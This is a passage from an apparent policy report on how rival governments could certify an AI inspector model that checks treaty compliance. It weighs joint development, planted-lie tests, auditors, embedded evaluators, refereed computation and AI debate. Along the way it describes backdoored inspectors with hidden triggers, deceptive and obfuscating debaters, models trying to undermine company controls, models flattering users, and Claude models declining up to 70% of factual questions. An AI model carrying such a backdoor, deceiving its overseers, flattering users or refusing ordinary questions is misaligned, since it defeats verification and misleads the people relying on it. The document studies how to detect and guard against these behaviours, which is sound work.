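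The laboratory would train one base model and make two versions of it, each adapted to one country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since even the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

This would put both countries at the same technical level, which is when Shulman thinks the honesty problem becomes relatively easy, but it would not solve the problem. Each country would adapt its own version, and that later training could add a loyalty hidden from the other side. The two versions would also share any mistakes in the base model, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between separately trained models. To settle disputes, the countries would need a third version that neither could adapt alone. The plan also brings back the suspicion it was meant to remove,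 because each government could run a secret project alongside the joint one. To rule that out, they would need an inspector before the joint laboratory existed.

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research rivals can share at acceptable risk. They consider whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They think research on verification and on written protocols suits rivals best. They see more difficulty in shared infrastructure, which has many other uses, and in joint evaluations, because the methods testers sometimes need to bring out a model's full abilities would also help a rival get more out of its own models.

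On this analysis, A and B could share much of the inspector's development, including the definition of honesty, the rules for each stage and the tools for checking hashes. The training and the joint tests are riskier. The analysis covers research in general and leaves out the benefits of each area, so a government that urgently needed an inspector might accept more risk than the analysis suggests. Written protocols also carry some risk. Bucknall and colleagues note that both states and companies try to bend international standards towards their own interests.

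Twelve Chinese and Western authors develop the idea further in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, published on 24 November 2026). They describe how countries can turn general aims for AI into concrete claims that somebody can check, and they group these checks into oversight, proof and infrastructure. For a joint inspector, examples might be staff from both sides who watch the training, a cryptographic proof of which model wrote a verdict, and a data centre that both sides guard. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. The proposals are cautious, as some of the methods are much less mature than others and working arrangements will need more research, testing and involvement from governments and companies. Two of the authors, Siddiqui and Mindermann, also worked on the analysis by Bucknall and colleagues,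 so the two papers are not fully independent support for this kind of research.

AI companies have shown some interest too. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

### Objections to joint development

The country with the better technology has the most to lose from building a system jointly. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that there is some truth in the argument that Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of the same secrets anyway. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could matter a great deal, especially if progress speeds up. It sees less risk in cooperation on non-technical subjects such as risk-management frameworks.

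Goldstein and Salib take almost the opposite view. They want ideas to leak between the two countries until neither is ahead. That will not persuade a government that expects to win the race. A small inspector built with widely known methods avoids much of the dispute. But it would have to be good enough to detect a sophisticated forgery, and the closer A brings it to the state of the art, the more B learns from it.

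Each side's engineers would also work beside people whom the other side's intelligence service may have recruited. The LessWrong post *if you can't trust then verify* describes each side's fear that the other's spies would secretly add something to a shared design, or learn secrets through connected networks. It concludes that chips both sides trust probably can't be achieved, but that adversaries can agree to physical inspection. For A and B, that favours a closed building, published methods and staff who arrive without their own devices.

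Joint projects are usually slow. The experts of the Trilateral Initiative normally met five times a year for six years without finishing. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, the fusion reactor that rival powers are building together, which is nine years behind schedule. An AI inspector that took as long to build would be ready several generations of models too late. Politics can also interrupt the work at any point. Kimmel recalls that China suspended several military, police and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

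Mayhew concludes from such delays that governments do not pay for the technical work until they have the political will for an agreement, and by then it is too late to have the tools ready. Scientists can avoid this by starting early, as the American and Russian laboratories did when they kept working on the plutonium box after their governments had lost interest. A and B could build and test a small inspector now, without promising to use it.

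The hardest objection to answer is that a joint inspector gives up the benefit of a second model that makes different mistakes. In the earlier example, a second model's agreement cut the risk of a wrong answer from 10% to 6.5%. The two teams building the joint model may also overlook the same flaw, since they will have read the same research and come to think alike while working together. Each side could keep its own model, compare it with the joint model, and investigate any disagreement. This would take little extra effort and would also help reveal a loyalty that somebody had trained into the joint model.

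### Planting lies for the inspector to catch

A and B could measure the inspector's weaknesses by trying to fool it. Suppose each prepares 100 dossiers about imaginary data centres, half of them honest and half containing a concealed violation. Each side publishes a fingerprint of its answer key, the inspector judges all 200 dossiers, and both sides then reveal their answer keys. If the inspector catches all 100 lies and raises few false alarms, the two sides can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3% of lies of the kinds they planted.

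Comparing the two halves may be more informative than the total. If the inspector catches 45 of B's 50 lies but only 30 of A's, chance would produce so wide a gap only about once in a thousand trials. The inspector might favour A, or A might be better at lying. The two sides can find out by swapping the countries' names in all the dossiers and repeating the trial. If the inspector now misses more of the lies B wrote, the names caused the gap. If it still misses the ones A wrote, A's forgers are more skilful.

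Each side has a reason not to test the inspector properly. A forgery that fails reveals its method to the other side, so A may save its best one for when it wants to cheat. A state that hopes to discredit the inspector can submit dossiers so ambiguous that no honest examiner could judge them. The organisers could reduce the second problem by admitting only dossiers that human experts can decide correctly when they have the full facts, but nobody can force A to reveal its best forgery.

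A variation would work on real inspections too. First, A submits its genuine records for the quarter. Inside the sealed room, a program that both sides have examined makes 19 copies and inserts signs of a violation into ten of them. The inspector judges all 20 sets without being told which is the original. If A hid a trigger in its records, every copy also contains it, so an inspector rigged to clear A whenever the trigger is present will also clear the ten copies with planted violations. To avoid detection, A would need a model that could distinguish inserted violations from real ones, or that misreported only one kind of violation that B had not thought to insert.

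This would test the inspector again every quarter, under conditions in which lying would be advantageous. It would not expose records that were already false when A submitted them, since the copies would contain the same false information. Someone would also have to keep the answer keys and decide whether a disputed dossier was fair, and neither side would want the other to do it.

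## Certification by a third party or by the rival itself

An outside body could keep the answer keys and settle such disputes. It could also act as a certifier, a body that examines a system and vouches for it to people who cannot examine it themselves. It would then carry out the whole examination and report to both sides. A might let a certifier into rooms where it would never admit B's experts. A country with few experts of its own could also rely on a certifier.

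B then has to trust the certifier instead of A. The certifier must be skilled enough to recognise a rigged model, and A must give it all the access it needs. It must also be independent enough to report what it finds, whoever that hurts.

In the running example, B has ruled out an accident, is 62.5% sure that the inspector is honest and needs to be about 88% sure. Suppose an independent certifier never fails an honest model, and a certifier under A's influence passes everything. Write *d* for the share of rigged models that an independent certifier would catch, which depends on its skill and access, and *i* for B's belief that this certifier is independent. After a pass, B's belief in the inspector's honesty is:

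P(honest | certified) = 0.625 / [0.625 + 0.375(1 − id)]

| B's belief that the certifier is independent | Catches 58% of rigged models | Catches 90% | Catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 80% | 76% | 86% | 89% |
| 60% | 72% | 78% | 81% |

The 58% is the best tool's result in the experiments with planted behaviours. That rate is too low to satisfy B even if B trusts the certifier completely. A perfect examiner would also fail to satisfy B if B were only 60% sure that the examiner was independent. If the certifier catches 90% of rigged models, B must be about 86% sure of the certifier's independence to be satisfied.

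### The four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much an audit of an AI company can prove. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits but does not intend to conduct them. Some of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits.

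| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes for granted | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an interface; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the systems' internal workings; samples of logs and training data; staff in several departments | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
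| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and computing records; any process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the chips, with surprise inspections by several separate teams | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat, and well-studied cryptography is sound | Several million dollars a year |

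At the first level, an auditor might report that it questioned the inspector for three weeks and found no sign of dishonesty. At the second, it could reproduce some of A's own tests and confirm that A had not chosen only the flattering ones. B would learn little about deliberate rigging from either. The third level should expose most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues expect that when the stakes are very high, someone who believes the company would take any opportunity to cheat would still not rely on such an audit, and B is in that position.

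The fourth level is meant to rule out material deception by the company, even if the company has ample resources and tries hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and think it may be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China on safety standards. In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make the third possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, but they were very unsure of both dates.

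Auditors still lack much of what they need, namely the equipment described earlier: chips that can prove what they are running, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and a full account of the company's computing power. They also need a place to work where the company cannot watch their tests and they cannot take its secrets. The trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used only small systems that were not in commercial use. There are no detailed, generally accepted criteria for passing an audit. Qualified people are also scarce, and Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, notes that the companies under audit often lure them away with large offers.

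Even with all this in place, a fourth-level auditor might not recognise a backdoor. The auditor is guaranteed to have seen the weights and the training data, but would still have to search them with the same imperfect methods that B's experts have. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels mainly to reveal hidden training runs, secret versions of a model and selective disclosure. An audit at this level could therefore assure B that A had no secret second version of the inspector, but leave B less sure that the disclosed version had no backdoor.

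The warning about examining the wrong thing also applies to the inspector. A company usually has many versions of a model, and an auditor may correctly approve the best-behaved one when a different one will be used. An inspector's certificate should give the hash of its weights, describe the software and instructions around it, and lapse when any of these change. If A refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, A could withhold the one record that mattered and still receive a certificate, with the omission mentioned only in a footnote.

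### Britain's examination of Huawei

The most complete precedent for inspecting a distrusted supplier's product is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, opened it in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff searched for weaknesses in the source code of equipment that British operators used. They held high-level British security clearances, but Huawei employed them and paid for the centre.

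In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to do the work. The government kept the staff on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ a leading role in choosing senior staff. In 2014 it also set up an oversight board, which the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ, later chaired. A Huawei executive was the deputy chair, and the board included members from government and the British telephone companies. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

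In its first three annual reports, the board concluded that the centre had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 it offered only "limited assurance", partly because the centre could not show that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's build process was so untidy that compiling the same source did not reliably produce the same file. In 2019 the board reported no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before, and said nobody could be confident that the source matched the running code until Huawei fixed its build process.

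The examiners also found very poor engineering. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common security library, and some of those versions had known flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That was probably a fair reading of the evidence, but among so many careless mistakes, a spy could plant one that looked ordinary, and examiners who found it could not tell it from the others.

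In January 2020 the government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks. In July it reversed this decision, banning operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and requiring them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The centre had not found a Chinese backdoor in the meantime. But US sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British officials concluded that they could not be sure the replacements were secure. The government was also under strong political pressure from Washington and from its own members of parliament.

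The centre worked well in one respect that matters to B, since people on Huawei's payroll repeatedly gave the British government bad news about the company. They did so because the government vetted them and its own experts read their findings. But the board, whose early conclusions were favourable, could give only limited assurance in 2018, after years of privileged access to readable source code. With an AI inspector, it would be easier to confirm that copies match, since A and B can compare hashes of the weights, but the weights would be much harder to understand than source code. A could also lose its certificate for reasons outside its control, as Huawei did when the sanctions changed its supply of chips.

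### A neutral supplier with secret owners

Crypto AG, a company near Zug in Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries in the second half of the twentieth century. Many governments bought from it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had weaknesses built into many of the machines and read the messages of customers including Iran, Argentina and Pakistan. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Journalists from the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the story in 2020.

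Customers could test the machines they bought, but American experts had designed some of them so that their output looked random in ordinary statistical tests yet repeated often enough for the experts to break the code. Most employees did not know who owned the company. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he had nothing to confess. His sincerity was not evidence that the machines were secure, just as an examiner's honesty is little evidence of who chose the examiner's tools.

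A rule requiring certifiers to disclose their owners would not have exposed Crypto AG, because its owners had gone to great trouble to hide. Swiss nationality was no safeguard either, since a Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, because they suspected its ties to the West. Any neutral body that offers to certify an AI for China and the United States will face suspicion because of this history, and the United States, which benefited from the deception, will find it hard to argue that the suspicion is unreasonable.

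### Certification by the rival

B trusts its own experts, so it could be the certifier. If it has the skill and A grants the access, its approval should also persuade other countries. Suppose an onlooker in a third country is 62.5% sure that A's inspector is honest. B catches 58% of rigged models, but the onlooker thinks B would also falsely fail a model 40% of the time when it had found nothing against it. If B passes the inspector anyway, the onlooker becomes 80% sure, the same as after a pass from an impartial examiner with B's skill. If B fails it, the onlooker is still 47% sure, whereas a fail from an impartial examiner would convince the onlooker that the inspector was rigged. B therefore needs to support an accusation with evidence that others can reproduce, such as a working trigger.

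CAISI's unflattering evaluation of DeepSeek had this weakness as a piece of certification, since it came from the government of DeepSeek's competitors.

In June and July 2025, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic, by agreement, each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their findings in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale, and each company switched off some outer filters that would have blocked the tests.

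OpenAI and Anthropic each found faults in the other's models. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated crimes such as planning an attack. It also reported that nearly all the models, including its own, flattered users. Rivals can evidently report faults in each other's models without ending their cooperation, and can sometimes rate the other's model above their own.

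The exercise provided only weak certification. The companies worked through the ordinary interface, without the weights or training data, so it corresponded roughly to the first assurance level. Each used tests it had developed on its own models, and Anthropic warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Neither had much reason to suspect a planted loyalty, and both had reason to be polite because each was about to read what the other had written. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude shortly before the results appeared, over alleged violations of its terms of service, although it said that access for safety testing would continue. B would therefore need a right of access that A could not withdraw during a dispute.

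### Evaluators inside the companies

The largest recent experiment with outside examiners began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The outsiders would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

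Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision because Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR, the non-profit that Amodei suggested as an evaluator, has few staff. It has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its offices are in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR deserves credit for disclosing these connections, but B would take them seriously.

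The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. But an evaluator often needs facts that a company regards as trade secrets to judge the risk.

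Anthropic announced its terms for METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

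An earlier assessment, which METR published on 5 November, is one example of this. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks and took no payment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to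 check, but argued that the evidence would have shown other developers how to go faster. He added that the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators.

McCandlish may well have been right about the risk. But B receives a conclusion about an American company from an American non-profit, with most of the best evidence missing. Brundage and colleagues offer a partial remedy at their third level, where an oversight body receives the uncensored report and can inspect the audit itself. If B had a seat on that body, it could read the evidence in a guarded room, and the evidence would not have to be made public.

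METR does contradict the company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. These disagreements about research speed are signs that METR is independent of Anthropic, but they cannot show whether it would expose a backdoor that the American government had asked for, which B would also want to know.

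OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the London-based evaluator Apollo Research, describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's controls. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the work closest to B's question, a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation.

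Critics say this is much less than an employee's access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

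Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic will directly pay its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client as a threat to its independence. Their third level requires someone other than the company to pay the evaluator.

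Even with better access and funding, Apollo's evaluations would not match B's needs. Apollo is looking for models that covertly work against their developer, so an inspector rigged to serve its developer could pass honestly. Embedded evaluators would be more useful to B for what they might notice by accident, such as an unexplained training run or an engineer with a guilty conscience, which makes the rules about private conversations especially important. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier, and somebody who wanted to plant a loyalty would probably do so during training.

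### What Chinese regulators can demand

The American arrangements depend on promises, but Chinese regulators have legal powers over companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. During an inspection, it must explain the source, size and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithm works, and give the regulators technical help. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had visited companies' offices and asked their models batches of questions.

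On paper, this is more than METR or Apollo can insist on, but the regulators are looking for different things. The rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", and much of the testing concerns forbidden political content. A model that faithfully repeated a false official account of a data centre would easily pass such a test. Under the accompanying technical standard, developers should have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data. If 300 documents in a billion taught the model a hidden loyalty, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 800 chance of including any of them.

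Washington would not accept a certificate from these regulators, because they belong to the government it suspects. Their powers could still help an agreement. If China were A, its government could order a company to admit an agreed team of examiners and let them stay. An American administration would probably need a new law or the company's consent to do the same.

### An evaluator both governments could accept

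An evaluator can be independent of a company without being independent of the company's country. METR may be independent enough of Anthropic to satisfy a British or American customer. But the Chinese government would see Americans examining an American model, and the US government would object in the same way to a Chinese institute examining a Chinese model, even if the institute had no connection with the developer. A body in a third country avoids that objection but may lack the skill, since most people who understand the leading models have worked for their developers or hope to.

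International inspectorates have faced a similar problem. A country under inspection by the IAEA, the nuclear agency, can object to particular inspectors to keep out people it believes are spies, but it can also use this right to exclude the most capable inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country, according to the agency's head. There are so few qualified AI examiners that a handful of objections could leave a certifier unable to work. A and B could each have a fixed number of objections, which they must use before the examiners learn which questions they will investigate.

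A mixed team would bring expertise from both countries. If A and B appoint two members each and a neutral chair has the casting vote, the chair effectively decides, and each side has a strong incentive to influence the chair. If approval must be unanimous, B's members can block certification of an honest model. It may work better not to vote. Each side's members would write their own report from the same evidence, and any accusation would have to include a demonstration that the others could repeat. A's members would rightly guard A's secrets during the work, but they could also use secrecy as a pretext for obstruction, so the team's log should record every refused request.

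Using several separate certifiers would make bribery harder. Suppose each would catch 90% of rigged models if it were independent of A, and B is 80% sure that each one is. They all use the same methods, so they all miss the same 10%. A pass from one certifier leaves B 86% sure that the inspector is honest, just short of what it needs. A pass from a second certifier raises that to 92%, provided that A's influence over one doesn't make influence over the other more likely. A third raises it only to 94%, and adding more would leave it at about 94%, because they would all miss the same rigged models. Brundage and colleagues ask for separate teams with no shared dependencies at their fourth level, and say these teams may need members from more than one country.

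The second certifier adds the most if its interests oppose the first one's. A secret payment from A might corrupt two neutral institutes, but it is much less likely to corrupt an institute that answers to B's government. B's institute could condemn an honest model to get B out of the agreement, but A's institute would then have a strong motive to find the flaw in its reasoning. Both institutes would need to examine the same weights, with the same access, and commit to their findings before seeing each other's. Otherwise the second could wait for the first report and write the opposite.

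## Cross-examining one side's AI with the other's

Two institutes with opposed interests would each look for the flaw in the other's reasoning. AI models could do the same to each other, and B might then get useful answers from A's model without first deciding whether A had rigged it. This is possible because checking an argument is often much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If somebody suggests 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them, whether or not that person is honest.

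Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a country with weaker models could use them to question a rival's stronger one. The stronger model would have to give its arguments and evidence, keep its answers consistent and answer follow-up questions. Other rules might require it to run its experiments on camera and announce in advance what it will test. These would be part of the small set of rules described earlier, which he hopes only a truthful model could follow. Rivals would benefit less than if each had models it fully trusted, but he thinks the method might be enough for some critical questions.

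The rule that tests be announced in advance comes from science. Shulman said that perhaps half of the results in leading journals hold up when repeated, while studies that a journal accepted based on a plan filed in advance seem to hold up about as well as claimed. Under this rule, an inspector would publish which meters it will compare, and how large a gap counts as a violation, before it reads the records. A's model then couldn't try 50 comparisons and report only the one that made A look best.

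### Answers that carry their own proof

Cross-examination is simplest when an answer comes with a proof that a machine can check. Mathematicians write these proofs in languages such as Lean, where a small program checks every step against a fixed list of logical rules. B can write its own version of this program, which will either accept a proof from A's model or reject a particular step, even if the proof has a million steps. A backdoor could stop A's model from producing a proof, but it could not make a correct checker accept a false theorem.

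People can also prove things about software this way. In 2009, a team in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. A's model could write a similar proof that the software in a sealed electricity meter always passes on the reading it receives. B would not have to trust the model or the programmers.

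However, the proof covers only the statement as written. If A's model proves that every site on a list is within the limit, but the list omits a site, the reader is misled even though the proof is valid. People from both sides therefore have to agree on the wording of each statement, though each statement is far shorter than its proof.

Accusations are also easier to prove than denials. If B has an undeclared data centre, A's model can give its coordinates and A can photograph it. Proving that B has none would require searching everywhere.

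### Finding the first step where two calculations differ

Many results have no short proof. Suppose both countries run their own copies of an agreed open-weight inspector on the same records, and A reports "compliant" while B reports "violation". They ask a judge to decide, but the judge has only a laptop and cannot repeat the whole calculation.

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed how the judge, whom they call a referee, can still find out who is right. Each side hashes its computer's memory at different points in the calculation, and the referee uses the halving search described earlier for disputed training runs to find the first step where the two sides disagree.

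A trillion steps take about 40 rounds, because doubling 1 forty times gives about 1.1 trillion. Running a large model on ten million tokens might take a million times as many steps, but this adds only about 20 rounds. At the end, the referee repeats the one disputed step and sees who got it wrong. A liar can give any hash along the way, but it starts from a true point and ends at a false result, so at least one of its steps must be false.

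The referee doesn't need the full contents of the memory either. The sides can build each hash as a tree, hashing the memory cells in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one is left. To prove what one cell out of a billion contained, a side has to show only about 30 hashes.

The result is correct as long as one participant is honest, even if the referee doesn't know which one. This suits rivals because A and B are both participants, and each knows that it ran the calculation properly. Neither has to trust the referee much, since anyone can repeat the disputed step. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a later version of the same work, named the method and described tests of a prototype on commercial cloud servers.

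A side that wants to stall could take a day over each reply and make 40 rounds last 40 days. The referee can prevent much of this delay by asking for about 100 hashes in each round, which reduces the 40 rounds to six.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI models. In a dispute over training, the halving search leaves the referee with one training step to repeat, which is still a lot of work for a large model. Verde then finds the single operation within that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, where the sides disagree. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the agreed design of the model. If they disagree about what went into the operation, the hashes show who changed it. The referee has to calculate something only if they disagree about the result, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed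 to run the model.

The two sides do most of the extra work. They have to use software that always adds numbers in the same order, which roughly doubled the time needed to run a model with 8 billion weights. During a dispute, each side would also have to repeat less than 6% of the training if it had saved 20 checkpoints, or about 1% if it had saved 100, although 100 checkpoints would take up several terabytes. So far the software guarantees identical results only when each side uses a single chip, and large models need many.

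Arun and colleagues estimated that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. That estimate is now out of date, since the Sable system described earlier takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation. Proofs also work when A keeps the weights secret, whereas this method requires B to run the model.

Refereed computation does not protect anyone if both sides report the same false result, because then there is no dispute. Like a cryptographic proof, it also cannot detect forged records or a backdoor in the inspector.

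### From calculations to arguments

Most treaty disputes can't be settled by arithmetic. For example, A might say that a training run only improved an old model, while B might say that it created a new one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for judging such claims, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge less capable than either decides who wins.

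A debate can narrow a dispute much as the referee does. A's model says that the run was only an update and gives three reasons. B's model disputes the second, that the run started from last year's weights. A's model cites a log entry in support, and B's model replies that the file named in the entry did not exist on that date. The judge then has to decide only whether the file existed then. The judge reads one conversation, whereas a full account of the argument would cover a trillion possible conversations if each of twelve replies could have gone ten ways.

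Irving and colleagues stated this advantage in terms of complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited time who hears from one AI can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once supplied. A judge who hears two perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which contains the problems a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Real debaters are far from perfect. In the first experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed by each revealing a few pixels to a simple judge. With six pixels revealed, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

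The original proof also assumed that the honest debater could run an impractically long calculation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this requirement with a version of debate in which an honest debater with realistic computing power can win even if the dishonest one has exponentially more. This is encouraging for B, but it applies only to questions that the debaters can break into steps a person could judge.

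Debate also has a rule called cross-examination. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how a debater can at any point erase its opponent's memory of the debate, ask it whether a statement is true, and use the answer in the argument. In theory, this lets the judge settle an even larger class of problems.

The rule works like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Suppose A's model blames a cooling fault for a jump in power use at site 12. B's model then asks a second copy of A's model, which has not seen the conversation, what caused the jump. If the model is honest, both copies read the same maintenance record and give the same answer. If the first copy made up the fault, the second has to guess what it said. With 20 equally plausible explanations, it has a 5% chance of choosing the same one.

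Cross-examination catches improvised lies better than prepared ones. A could train its model to give the same excuse every time or put the fault in the maintenance record. B also needs proof of which model answered, to be sure that the second copy has the same weights and no hidden notes from the first.

### Arguments too long to fault

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of a debate about whether a very large number is prime. Suppose it is not prime, but A's model says it is. A's model could divide the possible factors into 10,000 ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean finding a factor, which can be too hard for both models.

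A judge has no good response to an argument that is too long to settle. If the judge requires B's model to name the false claim, A's model wins with a false argument. If the judge throws out all such arguments, honest models lose whenever the truth is complicated. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can use such arguments to force a draw. In a real inspection, A's model might do this by explaining a site's power use with 10,000 small entries for cooling, maintenance and testing.

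The 2025 proposal, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires B's model to find the mistake. A's model, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and B's model, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. A's model can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. B's model can give each of the 10,000 claims a 99.99% chance of being true, which still amounts to expecting one false claim among them. To win, A's model would have to show that one of the estimates was badly wrong, which it cannot do if it cannot find the mistake either.

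The proof depends on two conditions. First, the honest debater needs about as much computation as its opponent. If A's model can work out where the mistake is and B's cannot, A's model can exploit that knowledge, so the method protects B least when A is far ahead. Second, the conclusion must be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't reverse it. A claim about a site's total power use is stable if the site is well below the limit, because one wrong entry hardly changes the total. The claim that A has never broken the agreement is not stable, because one false entry in 10,000 would make it wrong.

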